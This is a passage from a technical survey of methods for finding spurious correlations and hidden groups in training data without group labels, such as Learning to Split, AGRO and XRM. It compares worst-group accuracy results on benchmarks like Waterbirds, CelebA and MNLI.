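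The last rule resembles GEORGE, but it clusters across classes instead of within them. Ordinary clustering tended to produce clusters with a single label, which leaves no minority to find. Reif and Schwartz therefore trained a new model to predict an initial set of clusters, then clustered that model's features. They chose the settings for this procedure by the size of the accuracy drop it caused on another dataset, SST-2, so the "fixed" rule includes a small search for splits that defeat a model.

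The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a language model, on the anti-biased test examples. QQP is a dataset of question pairs, and the task is to recognize duplicates.

| Rule | MNLI, full training set | MNLI, biased training set | QQP, full training set | QQP, biased training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dynamics | 59.9% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| Partial input | 79.7% | 68.2% | 78.6% | 60.3% |
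| Minority labels | 71.9% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 31.3% |

This comparison changes only the training set and keeps the test examples the same, whereas the 79.4% and 27.8% that Bao and Barzilay report for MNLI come from different test examples. Part of their difference may therefore be due to examples that are hard under any training. In the table, the examples chosen by training dynamics are clearly of that kind. The model gets only about 60% of them right even after training on everything, and removing similar examples from the training set lowers accuracy by another 8 to 10 points. The minority-label examples are easier, but accuracy on them depends far more on the training set. A random training set of the same size as the biased one barely lowered the scores, so the amount of data did not cause the drops.

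There is also evidence that the minority-label rule finds real shortcuts. Reif and Schwartz tested their MNLI models on HANS, a hand-built set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading. On the non-entailment pairs, accuracy fell from 56.5% with the full training set to 2.9% with the biased one. The rule was given no information about word overlap, yet it removed the examples that had kept the model from relying on overlap completely.

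When Reif and Schwartz put 20% of the anti-biased examples back into the training set, the model recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Further examples helped less, and even with 70% restored, the model did not match one trained on the full set. Two debiasing methods applied to the biased training set, with no examples restored, gained at most 1.8 points because the set had so few counterexamples to learn from.

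### Task Discovery

In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) call any division of a set of images into two classes a task. They look for tasks that a network learns easily, whether or not a person would think of them. They measure this with the agreement score, which is how often two networks trained on the same task from different random starting points give the same answer on new images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the score is close to 0.5 for random labels and around 0.85 for tasks based on human labels, such as one group of five object types against another.

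Atanov and colleagues then search for high-scoring tasks by backpropagating through the training of both networks, which Bao and Barzilay had rejected as too computationally demanding. To make this feasible, Atanov and colleagues stop each training run after 50 steps. An extra term in the objective keeps the discovered tasks different from one another. Some of these tasks seem to depend on colour, such as separating images with a lot of blue from those with a lot of orange.

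A discovered task *τ*<sub>d</sub> can then serve as a shortcut for a human task *τ*<sub>h</sub>. The adversarial split puts an image in the training set if the two agree and in the test set if they do not:

$$X_{\text{train}} = \{x : \tau_h(x) = \tau_d(x)\}, \qquad X_{\text{test}} = \{x : \tau_h(x) \ne \tau_d(x)\}$$

If τ<sub>h</sub> is the animal and τ<sub>d</sub> the background, this gives the learned split of the polar bear example. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have more than two classes, Atanov and colleagues divide the classes into two sets and link the discovered task to these sets. For ImageNet and CelebA, they use the outputs of an untrained network with random weights instead of running the search. These outputs are also easy for another network to learn.

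| Dataset | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet | 59% | 29% |

The two kinds of split have the same sizes and class proportions. When Atanov and colleagues paired tasks and one had a clearly higher agreement score, the network usually followed that one. This gives a rough way to predict which of two perfectly correlated features a network will learn.

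However, these splits create the correlation they expose. The discovered tasks agree with the human labels on only about half of the images, so they barely predict the label in the full dataset. They become shortcuts only when the split removes every image where they disagree with the label from the training set. The drop in accuracy shows which features the network tends to learn when more than one fits the training labels, but the original dataset may contain no such shortcut.

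Learning to Split is open to the same objection. Suppose the polar bear dataset had 25 images of each combination, so that the background did not predict the animal. The Splitter could put the 50 matching images in the training split and the 50 mismatched ones in the testing split. A Predictor that used the background would then score 0% on the testing split, Ω<sub>2</sub> would be zero and Ω<sub>1</sub> only 0.14. The search might never find this split, since the background would not help the Predictor on the first random split, but the objective does not rule it out. A user who has identified the feature behind a split should therefore check whether it predicts the label in the whole dataset.

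A person may not be able to see the feature a network relies on. Atanov and colleagues built a task in which the label depends only on how green one particular pixel is, so a person comparing the two classes would see no pattern. Networks learned the task with 96% test accuracy, and their accuracy hardly changed when every other pixel was random noise.

The shortcuts a split exposes also depend on the model. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a CIFAR-10 training set in which the human label agreed with two discovered tasks, one that suits a simple fully connected network and one that suits ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They then trained a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled images. When those images contradicted only the fully connected network's preferred task, that network reached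 89.2% and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. When they contradicted only ResNet-18's preferred task, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. The two networks had learned different shortcuts from the same training data, so a split found with one Predictor may miss the shortcut that another network would use.

### Splytters and the limits of dissimilarity

Many fixed rules for splitting data use only the similarity between examples. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) collects 31 splitting methods in a Python library released in November 2026. Each method takes a list of embeddings (numerical vectors that an encoder computes from text, images or sound) and returns the examples for each split. Some methods aim to make the splits as different as possible, others aim to make them similar, and a few also use the class labels.

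For the text experiments, Larson and Shah trained a linear classifier on fixed embeddings, with 70% of the examples in the training split. The table shows how many points the accuracy, averaged over the classes, fell with each method compared with a random split. The classifier predicts the type of a question in TREC, the sentiment of a sentence from a film review in SST-2, and the topic of a news item in AG News.

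| Method | Test examples | TREC | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Far from the centre of the data | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| Minimum cut | Weakly linked to the training split in a similarity graph | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 |
| Maximum discrepancy | Chosen to maximize a statistical distance between the splits | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Minority labels, extended | Minority labels in each cluster, plus their neighbours | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 |
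| Stratified random | Random, with fixed class proportions | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

On SST-2, the minimum cut separated short sentences from long ones, with an average of 7.2 words in the training split and 15.3 in the testing split. A classifier trained to tell which split a sentence came from had an AUROC of 0.995, but the sentiment classifier lost no accuracy on the longer sentences.

Two parts of a dataset can look completely different without revealing a shortcut. A split reveals one only if some feature's link to the label changes between the parts and the classifier relies on that feature. Splitting by sentence length did not meet these conditions. Learning to Split would not have kept that split, because the Predictor would classify most of the long sentences correctly and the gap loss would push them back into the training split.

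The reverse inference is also unsafe. The distance method lowered the SST-2 score by 29.1 points, but it selects unusual sentences, and a classifier can do badly on those because it has seen few like them. Larson and Shah recommend reporting both how different the splits are and the model's accuracy on each.

The split a fixed rule produces can also depend on choices that a user may not notice, such as the encoder or the number of clusters. When Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters from 5 to 200 on 12 datasets, the accuracy drop from the extended minority-label method changed by a median of 15.9 points. With 31 methods available, a user can also easily pick one that makes a model look fragile or robust, so Larson and Shah advise reporting the random split alongside any other.

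## Using discovered splits as groups when no bias labels exist

A hard split shows where a classifier fails but does not fix the classifier. Bao and Barzilay therefore use the Splitter's decisions as substitutes for the missing group labels when they train a new model with group DRO and when they choose which version of that model to keep.

### From a split to groups

Once the Splitter is ready, the procedure takes three steps:

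1. For each training example, draw a decision *z* from the Splitter's probability, with 1 for the training split and 0 for the testing split. Each combination of class label *y* and decision *z* is a discovered group.
2. Train a new network with group DRO on these groups.
3. Apply the same Splitter to the validation data, form groups in the same way, and keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy on its worst discovered group.

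The split alone only records whether an example fits the shortcut. The class label supplies the rest, as a perfect split of Waterbirds would show:

| Class | Training split | Testing split |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | On water | On land |
| Landbird | On land | On water |

These four discovered groups are the same as the human-annotated ones, although the algorithm received no background labels. If group DRO used only the two splits as its groups, the 184 landbirds on water would outweigh the 56 waterbirds on land in the average loss of the testing split. MNLI has three classes, so its two splits give six groups.

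### Results with and without validation labels

Bao and Barzilay compared this procedure with earlier methods on three datasets, taking many of the earlier methods' results from other papers. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with and without human group labels for model selection. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of examples with the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, without | Waterbirds, with | CelebA, without | CelebA, with | MNLI, without | MNLI, with |
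|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.8% | 72.6% | 41.1% | 47.2% | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% | 62.2% | 70.2% |
| EIIL | 64.5% | 78.7% | 41.7% | 77.8% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% | 64.4% | 72.6% |
| Learning to Split with group DRO | 86.1% | – | 83.3% | – | 72.1% | – |
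| Group DRO, true groups | – | 91.4% | – | 88.9% | – | 77.7% |

Without bias labels on the validation data, the earlier methods did no better than ERM on Waterbirds and hardly better on CelebA. Learning to Split, also without these labels, did about as well as Just Train Twice did with them.

Learning to Split reports an average improvement of 23.4%, measured in percentage points over the best earlier result on each dataset. The gains are 21.3 points over ERM on Waterbirds, 41.6 over EIIL on CelebA and 7.4 over EIIL on MNLI, so CelebA contributes more than half of the total. However, average accuracy on CelebA fell to 87.2%, compared with 95.8% for ERM and 92.9% for group DRO with true groups.

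The comparison also changes both training and model selection. Learning to Split uses its own groups for each, while the scores of 62.5% and 40.6% for Just Train Twice come from selection by average accuracy. Since Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for model selection, part of the 23.4 points may come from the Splitter's validation groups. Selecting Just Train Twice with the same validation groups would show how much.

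The Waterbirds result has a further advantage because the Splitter also trained on the balanced validation images. These raised the number of waterbirds on land in its training data from 56 to 189, and they later helped select the final model. Although the algorithm received no background labels, whoever balanced the validation images had to know that the background matters.

CelebA and MNLI are fairer tests. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the Splitter was given their validation data too, but this matters little because those data are about as skewed as the training data. Blond men make up 0.92% of the CelebA validation set and 0.85% of the training set. The largest gain was on CelebA, so the method does not depend on balanced validation data.

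### A simpler use of the validation labels

Bao and Barzilay also tested a baseline that earlier papers had overlooked. If the validation set has labels for the spurious attribute, one can train a network to predict the attribute, run it on the training data, and use its predictions to form groups for group DRO.

| Dataset | Labelled validation examples | Accuracy of the attribute predictor | Worst-group accuracy with its groups |
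|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 94.8% | 88.2% |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 97.7% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82,462 | 99.9% | 77.7% |

This baseline beat all five earlier methods in the comparison that used the labels only for tuning, by an average of 4.8 points over the best of them. On CelebA and MNLI it matched group DRO with true groups. A method that tunes on thousands of group labels should therefore at least do better than a model that trains on them. On MNLI, the predictor is unnecessary, because anyone who knows that negation is the shortcut can search the training set for the four negation words.

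The baseline looks less attractive if labels are expensive, so it matters how few labels it needs. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) develops the same idea for small labelled sets. It trains an attribute predictor on the labelled examples and on the predictor's own confident guesses for unlabelled ones. It divides the unlabelled data into parts so that the predictor never trains on the examples it will finally label.

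When groups differ greatly in size, a predictor that trains on its confident guesses learns mostly from the common groups, because it becomes confident about them first. On CelebA with a single confidence threshold, blond men made up 0.68% of the guesses it trained on. Nam and colleagues fix the threshold for the smallest group and raise the others until every group contributes about the same number of examples. This increased the share of blond men to 29.5%.

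The next table gives worst-group accuracy when group DRO uses the predicted groups.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of the validation set | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
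| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

On CelebA, 5% of the validation set is 993 faces, of which only eight are blond men. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives each example a probability of belonging to each group, instead of a single predicted group. On Waterbirds, with 5% of the validation labels, it beat Spread Spurious Attribute by 2.1 points.

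Users should therefore label a few hundred examples and train a predictor if they can name the attribute, and use Learning to Split if they cannot.

### AGRO: learning the groups and the classifier together

Learning to Split finishes its split before robust training begins. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, set up a game between two networks instead. A grouper gives each example *i* a probability *p*<sub>φ</sub>(*g* | *i*) of belonging to group *g*, and a classifier with parameters θ tries to do well on the worst group. In simplified form, the objective is

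$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \max_g \; \frac{\sum_i p_\phi(g \mid i)\, \ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i p_\phi(g \mid i)}$$

where *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's loss on example *i*. The fraction is the average loss of a group. The grouper tries to make the largest of these averages as high as possible, and the classifier tries to lower it.

The grouper is a small network that takes only certain features of each example as input, so similar examples tend to end up in the same group. If it could place each example freely, it would group together those with the highest loss. The features include the class label, the representations from a pretrained and a fine-tuned model, and the predictions of ERM models that were not trained on that example.

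The grouper can also put every example in one group, which reduces group DRO to ERM. Paranjape and colleagues therefore start it from the clusters of Domino, a method for finding slices (coherent subsets of the data on which a model does poorly). Domino clusters examples by their features, labels and predictions together. In the experiments, the game lasted only one round. The classifier trained briefly by ERM, the grouper trained against it, and the classifier then trained on the resulting groups.

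The ablation compares sources of groups for group DRO. The scores are for the worst group of the negation shortcut on MNLI and for waterbirds on land.

| Source of the groups | MNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.0% | 90.2% |
| Clusters of features | 74.1% | 63.9% |
| Domino clusters | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| AGRO, without pretrained features | 79.2% | 94.7% |
| AGRO | 80.6% | 96.2% |

Clustering features alone gained nothing on MNLI and lost 26 points on Waterbirds. The ERM scores are much higher than in other papers because Paranjape and colleagues used stronger pretrained models. All five Waterbirds scores are multiples of 1/133. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the test set has 642, so the scores probably come from validation images. If so, the last two rows differ by two images, while feature clustering classified 35 fewer images correctly than ERM.

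AGRO can also improve accuracy for a shortcut that nobody labelled. On MNLI, ERM scored 45.5% on the worst group for word overlap. Group DRO, using groups based on true negation labels, scored 43.1%, while AGRO scored 51.8%. But AGRO does not always beat simpler methods. On blond men in CelebA, it scored 69.2%, compared with 75.8% for Just Train Twice and 86.8% for group DRO with true groups.

Like Learning to Split, AGRO selects models by their accuracy on the worst discovered groups. On MNLI, it scored 82.3% whether models were selected this way or by the known worst group. GEORGE scored 54.3% when selected by its own clusters and 76.0% when selected by the known group. Selection by discovered groups therefore depends on the quality of the groups, and an error in the grouping affects both training and selection.

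It is unclear how much AGRO's own results depend on known groups. The paper states that model selection used no known groups, but its appendix states that the authors tuned α, the fraction of the data that counts as the worst groups, by accuracy on the known worst group. The appendix lists α as one of the two settings to which AGRO is most sensitive.

### Whether people can recognize the groups

Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether the groups made sense to people. They took 15 groups with high error rates, five each from MNLI, CelebA and the film-review dataset SST-2. Annotators saw a few members of a group and two further examples, then chose which of the two belonged to the group. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

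The study had only 45 judgements, so the margin of error is at least 13 points either way. Annotators also saw the model's prediction for each example. Groups that start from Domino clusters tend to share a prediction, so some annotators may have matched predictions without recognizing a common feature. The groups in the study had fewer than 100 examples each and were much finer than those used to train with group DRO, so the result is weak evidence about the training groups.

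The annotators' explanations are more informative than the score. One MNLI group consisted of sentence pairs that the model classified as neutral when the second sentence contained a word such as *all*, *only* or *solely*. Another consisted of pairs containing opposites, such as *before* and *after*, which the model associated with contradiction. When Paranjape and colleagues asked for 500 groups on CelebA, one contained photographs of a red-haired celebrity whom the dataset labels as blond. The model's predictions for these photographs were correct, and robust training on them would have taught it the wrong label.

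### How accurate the groups must be

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied what happens when some attribute labels are wrong. They considered two methods that balance the groups, one by discarding examples from the larger groups and the other by giving more weight to the smaller ones. Suppose each of two minority groups has a true share π of the data, and a share *p* of the attribute labels is wrong at random. Each minority group then appears to have the share

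$$\pi' = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$$

The second term comes from majority examples with wrong attribute labels. The table shows the results for data in which minority examples make up 5% in total. The last column gives the actual share of minority examples after balancing, which should be 50%.

| Wrong attribute labels | Examples marked as minority | Of these, really minority | Real minority share after balancing |
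|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

When 5% of the labels are wrong, balancing gives the minority only half of its intended share. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on data with a simple symmetric structure, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as the share of wrong labels, *p*, rises, matching ERM when *p* is 50%.

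They then retrained the last layer of real networks with noisy attribute labels. On CelebA, 10% noise was enough to make the balancing methods do worse than a method that ignores attribute labels and gives more weight to examples that a strongly regularized linear classifier misclassifies. The noise hardly affected performance on Waterbirds, because the retraining data came from its balanced validation set. When every group has a quarter of the data, π′ is a quarter at any noise level.

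The errors in discovered groups are not random, so the next table shows how well the groups captured a real minority, blond men in CelebA. The 39% figure assumes that the accuracy Nam and colleagues report for each group holds across the training set.

| Source of the groups | Blond men captured | Share of blond men in the captured group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE, ERM features | 88% | 14% | 53.7% |
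| Spread Spurious Attribute, 5% of validation labels | 76% | 39% | 86.7% |
| GEORGE, BiT features | 68% | 93% | 87.3% |

Group DRO with true groups scores about 89% on this dataset. Missing a quarter or even a third of the blond men therefore lowered the score only slightly, and a group made up mostly of blond women could still be good enough. The comparison is imperfect because Spread Spurious Attribute used human labels for model selection and GEORGE did not.

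This seems to allow more errors in the groups than the results of Stromberg and colleagues do, since 10% random noise would leave a group that is about 35% blond men. The training method may explain the difference. Balancing sets the weights in advance from the apparent group sizes, while group DRO keeps raising a group's weight as long as its loss is the highest.

That same property makes group DRO vulnerable to wrong class labels. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes an experiment with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, in which 20% of the class labels in one of the large groups were wrong. The loss on that group stayed highest, so group DRO trained only on that group and not on the small one. A split that concentrates mislabelled examples, like the one Learning to Split produced on MNIST, could have the same effect.

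### Evidential Alignment

Later methods have obtained higher scores without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) retrains only the last layer of an ERM network, using half of the validation set. It first trains the layer to output an amount of evidence *e<sub>k</sub>* ≥ 0 for each of *K* classes, and computes the uncertainty

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)}$$

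which is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. It then trains the layer again on the same data, drawing equally from each class. Examples that the first version classified correctly have weight 1, and misclassified ones have weight *u*.

The published formula never gives a mistake more weight than a correct answer, because *u* cannot exceed 1, although the paper describes it as giving more weight to mistakes. If the evidence for two classes is 0 and 6, for example, a mistake has a weight of 0.25. Some of the improvement may therefore come from balancing the classes or from the validation data rather than from the uncertainty estimate.

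Model selection used the other half of the validation set and kept the version with the highest worst-class accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. For comparison, the neural classification trees in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA when selected by performance on the worst of their own groups.

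The Waterbirds score again depends on balanced validation images. Half of the validation set contains about 300 birds on mismatched backgrounds, more than the 240 in the whole training set. When only a tenth of the validation set was used for retraining, worst-group accuracy fell to 83.0%. CelebA and MNLI don't have such balanced validation data, and on them Evidential Alignment beat Learning to Split by 1.1 and 2.4 points, respectively.

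Selecting a model by its worst-class accuracy needs no group labels, but it can miss a failure on a small group. The CelebA validation set has 3,056 blond faces, of which 182 are men. A network that recognized blond hair in 89.1% of the women and 47.2% of the men, like the ERM network of Liu and colleagues, would still have 86.6% accuracy on the blond class.

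## XRM: splitting by errors on held-out data

A reference model that trains for too long stops making training errors, so there are no errors left to split the data by. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. With groups inferred from training errors, the final classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% if the reference model stopped training at the best moment, and 68% if it trained past that moment. ERM reached 61%, and group DRO with human labels reached 87%. The best moment is brief, and finding it requires a validation set with group labels. Their method, Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), uses errors on held-out data instead.

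Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use a simple model to explain why held-out errors last longer. Each example has a core feature, a spurious feature that is easier to learn, and random noise unique to that example. Without the noise, a linear classifier first relies on the spurious feature but has to switch to the core feature to fit the minority examples. The noise lets it memorize those examples instead. Bayat and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough noise dimensions, the classifier gets every training example right but follows the spurious feature on new ones, so its only errors are on held-out minority examples.

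### Two networks and their held-out mistakes

XRM trains two networks, the twins, at the same time:

1. Assign each training example at random to one twin. Each twin trains on its own half of the data and never on the other half.
2. At every training step, update both twins on their own halves, with a loss that gives each class equal weight.
3. For every example, take the prediction of the twin that does not train on it. With a probability that depends on that twin's confidence, replace the example's label with the prediction.
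4. After training, compare both twins' predictions with the original labels. If either twin is wrong about an example, put it in the minority environment. Put all other examples in the majority environment.

If the held-out twin gives its predicted class a probability *p*, and there are *C* classes, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes and 90% confidence, the probability of replacing the label is (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8. At 60% confidence it is 0.2, and at 50% it is zero, so twins that don't yet favor either class change no labels. Replacement flips a label only when the prediction differs from it. The label then stays flipped until the held-out twin changes its prediction, so two steps at 90% confidence flip a label with a probability of 96%.

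Step 4 also works on validation data, which neither twin has trained on. It has to compare the predictions with the original labels, because the twins learn to agree with the flipped ones. The program in the paper's appendix overwrites the training labels and then compares the predictions with the overwritten labels, so anyone who copies it would find almost none of the twins' mistakes.

### Why flipping strengthens the shortcut

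On Waterbirds, held-out errors alone would miss most of the worst group, since the ERM network of Pezeshki and colleagues classified about 62% of that group correctly at test time. XRM flips labels to make the twins worse at recognizing birds.

Of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, 240 have a mismatched background. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the current labels as the twins flip the labels of these images, assuming they flip no others.

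| Mismatched images with flipped labels | Background agrees with label | Bird agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 100% |
| 120 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 240 | 100% | 95.0% |

At first, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, but the background is easier to learn. The twins therefore learn the background first and make confident mistakes on some mismatched images. Each flip changes the label of one of these images to match its background. The twins then rely on the background more, make more mistakes, and cause more flips. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber".

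The last row shows why XRM doesn't need a precise stopping point. To fit the original labels perfectly, a network must recognize the birds or memorize the exceptions. Once all 240 labels have flipped, a network can fit them perfectly using only the background, so further training doesn't push it to learn anything else.

An experiment on the Dominoes dataset supports this explanation. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows a coat or a dress. The task is to recognize the clothing, but the digit agrees with the label in 99% of training images. Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits from the images and checked how the networks' outputs changed. An ERM network had used both halves, while the XRM network had relied almost entirely on the digit. Group DRO with XRM's groups then produced a classifier that hardly reacted to the digit. Its worst-group accuracy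 was 86.7%, compared with 50.7% for ERM and 85.3% for group DRO with the true groups.

After correcting the paper's swapped bird names, XRM's minority environment on Waterbirds contained no waterbirds on water, whereas they made up more than half of the images in Just Train Twice's error set. XRM's class-balanced loss probably helps, since it removes the advantage of guessing "landbird".

### Choosing the twins by counting flips

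The twins have their own settings, such as the learning rate. Pezeshki and colleagues try ten random combinations and keep the one with the most flipped labels at the end of training. They reason that each flip comes from a confident mistake on held-out data, and that such mistakes are a sign of reliance on a shortcut.

This rule uses no group labels, but twins can also flip many labels because they classify badly. On Waterbirds, twins that always predicted the class matching the background would flip 240 labels, while twins that classified every bird as a landbird could flip 1,113. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore discard any run in which the twins misclassify every example of a class. A less extreme failure could pass this check and still produce the most flips.

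The rule worked well on Waterbirds. The share of flipped labels correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy, and the combination with the most flips led to 87.3%. Many other combinations did almost as well, so the exact choice mattered little. The paper shows this correlation only for Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong and most labels are correct.

### Results on seven datasets

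As in Learning to Split, each combination of class label and environment is a discovered group. Group DRO trains with the groups on the training data, and the groups on the validation data are used for model selection. The table compares three sources of groups for group DRO. In the first column, the groups are just the classes. MetaShift and ImageNetBG are image datasets in which the surroundings or background can mislead a classifier.

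| Dataset | No group labels | Human labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| CMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| Average without CMNIST | 70.3% | 80.1% | 79.5% |

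XRM's eight-point lead over human labels comes entirely from CMNIST. On the other six datasets, human labels lead by about half a point, but XRM still achieves 94% of the improvement they bring.

Group DRO fails with human labels on CMNIST because the labels record which of the two handmade environments an image came from, not its colour. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both environments, so group DRO does not discourage a classifier from using it. XRM, like EIIL, instead puts images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in a second. A classifier that uses only colour gets every image in the second environment wrong.

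Labelling the colours avoids this problem. Group DRO with true colour groups reaches 73.1% in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, which is better than XRM. The handmade environments do work with IRM, the method Arjovsky and colleagues designed them for.

In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Pezeshki and colleagues reported that XRM slightly outperformed human labels, with an average worst-group accuracy of 80.9% against 80.6% on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments. XRM's average included a score of 91.8% for CelebA, which is also the average accuracy in the same row. Another table in that version gives XRM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 89.8%, which would lower its average across the four datasets to 80.4%. In the final version, XRM averages 80.4% on these datasets and human labels average 80.5%.

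### Weaker results with other training methods

XRM's groups are less useful when the final training method balances the groups instead of using group DRO. Excluding CMNIST, reweighting the groups averages 76.4% with XRM and 78.3% with human labels. Subsampling, which discards examples until all groups have the same size, averages 71.7% with XRM and 75.1% with human labels.

XRM does worst with subsampling on CivilComments, where it scores 44.6%. Human labels give 71.1%, and balancing only the classes gives 65.4%, so using XRM's groups was worse than using no groups. The cause is unclear. Reweighting with XRM's groups scores 72.2% on the same dataset, which suggests that the groups alone don't explain the low score, and the 2023 version reported 72.9% for subsampling. Subsampling with human labels also does badly on MNLI, where it averages 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points over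 ten runs.

XRM's groups also help little when used only for model selection. Across all seven datasets, ERM averages 58.3% when selected by worst-class accuracy, 60.1% when selected with XRM's groups, and 60.8% with human groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels were mainly useful for model selection, but they searched 50 combinations of settings per method, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues searched ten.

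### When there are more than two environments

XRM always makes two environments, however many the data contain. Pezeshki and colleagues tested whether two are enough on five datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model trains on several environments and is then tested on a new one. They used CORAL, a training method that makes the distribution of features similar across environments. Accuracy on the hardest new environment averaged 49.4% with XRM's environments, 49.3% with human-annotated ones and 46.7% for ERM.

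The environments XRM found did not always match the human-labeled ones. In one test on PACS, a dataset of pictures in different styles, the training data consisted of art, cartoons and sketches. XRM split the houses roughly by style, with 97% of the art images and none of the sketches in one environment. But it put all the dogs in a single environment, whatever their style. CORAL still reached 77.3% accuracy on the hardest PACS environment with XRM's split, compared with 77.7% with human labels and 71.6% with random environments. A split can therefore be useful without matching the categories a person would choose, though this makes it harder to interpret.

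### Using held-out predictions without groups

XRM reduces the twins' predictions to a yes-or-no decision about each example. Bayat and colleagues keep the probabilities and skip the groups. Their method, memorization-aware training, trains a new network *f* with the loss

$$\ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x)),\, y\big)$$

where *p̄* is the held-out prediction from XRM, adjusted for how often such predictions are right. Suppose *f* has learned nothing yet and gives both classes the same score. If the held-out prediction gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11. If it gave the correct label 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and the pull on the network's scores is nine times as strong. The shortcut already explains the first example, so the network learns mainly from the second.

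Without group labels, the method scores 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.9% on CelebA, 73.0% on MNLI and 68.1% on CivilComments. XRM with group DRO does equally well on Waterbirds, about a point worse on CelebA and MNLI, and four points better on CivilComments. The two methods use held-out predictions in very different ways but get similar results, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions themselves. However, Bayat and colleagues still rely on XRM's groups for model selection.

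### Did earlier methods all need labelled validation data?

Pezeshki and colleagues write that all the earlier discovery methods they discuss, including Learning to Split, assume a validation set with human group labels. This is wrong for Learning to Split, because Bao and Barzilay select their final model using groups from the Splitter. The comparison in the XRM paper also lists Learning to Split's scores among those of methods that use no validation labels. The claim is also wrong for GEORGE, which selects its model by accuracy on its worst cluster.

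A narrower version of the claim is true. Without validation labels, the average score across Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments falls from 76.2% to 58.9% for Just Train Twice and from 68.9% to 56.9% for Learning from Failure. Pezeshki and colleagues call Just Train Twice the second-best method without labels, but their table also includes bias amplification, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues, at 79.8%, only 0.6 points below XRM. Learning to Split has no CivilComments score, but it averages 80.5% on the other three datasets, compared with 83.1% for XRM.

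XRM has a clearer advantage in speed. On the same graphics processor, one run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes with XRM and 20 hours with Learning to Split. Some of this difference arose because XRM trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen image network. Pezeshki and colleagues also found that the worst-group accuracy of Learning to Split varied by up to seven points in either direction when they changed its target split size and stopping rule. Bao and Barzilay avoid group labels by leaving the split size at a default value, whereas XRM has a rule for choosing its settings.

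### When the easy feature is the right one

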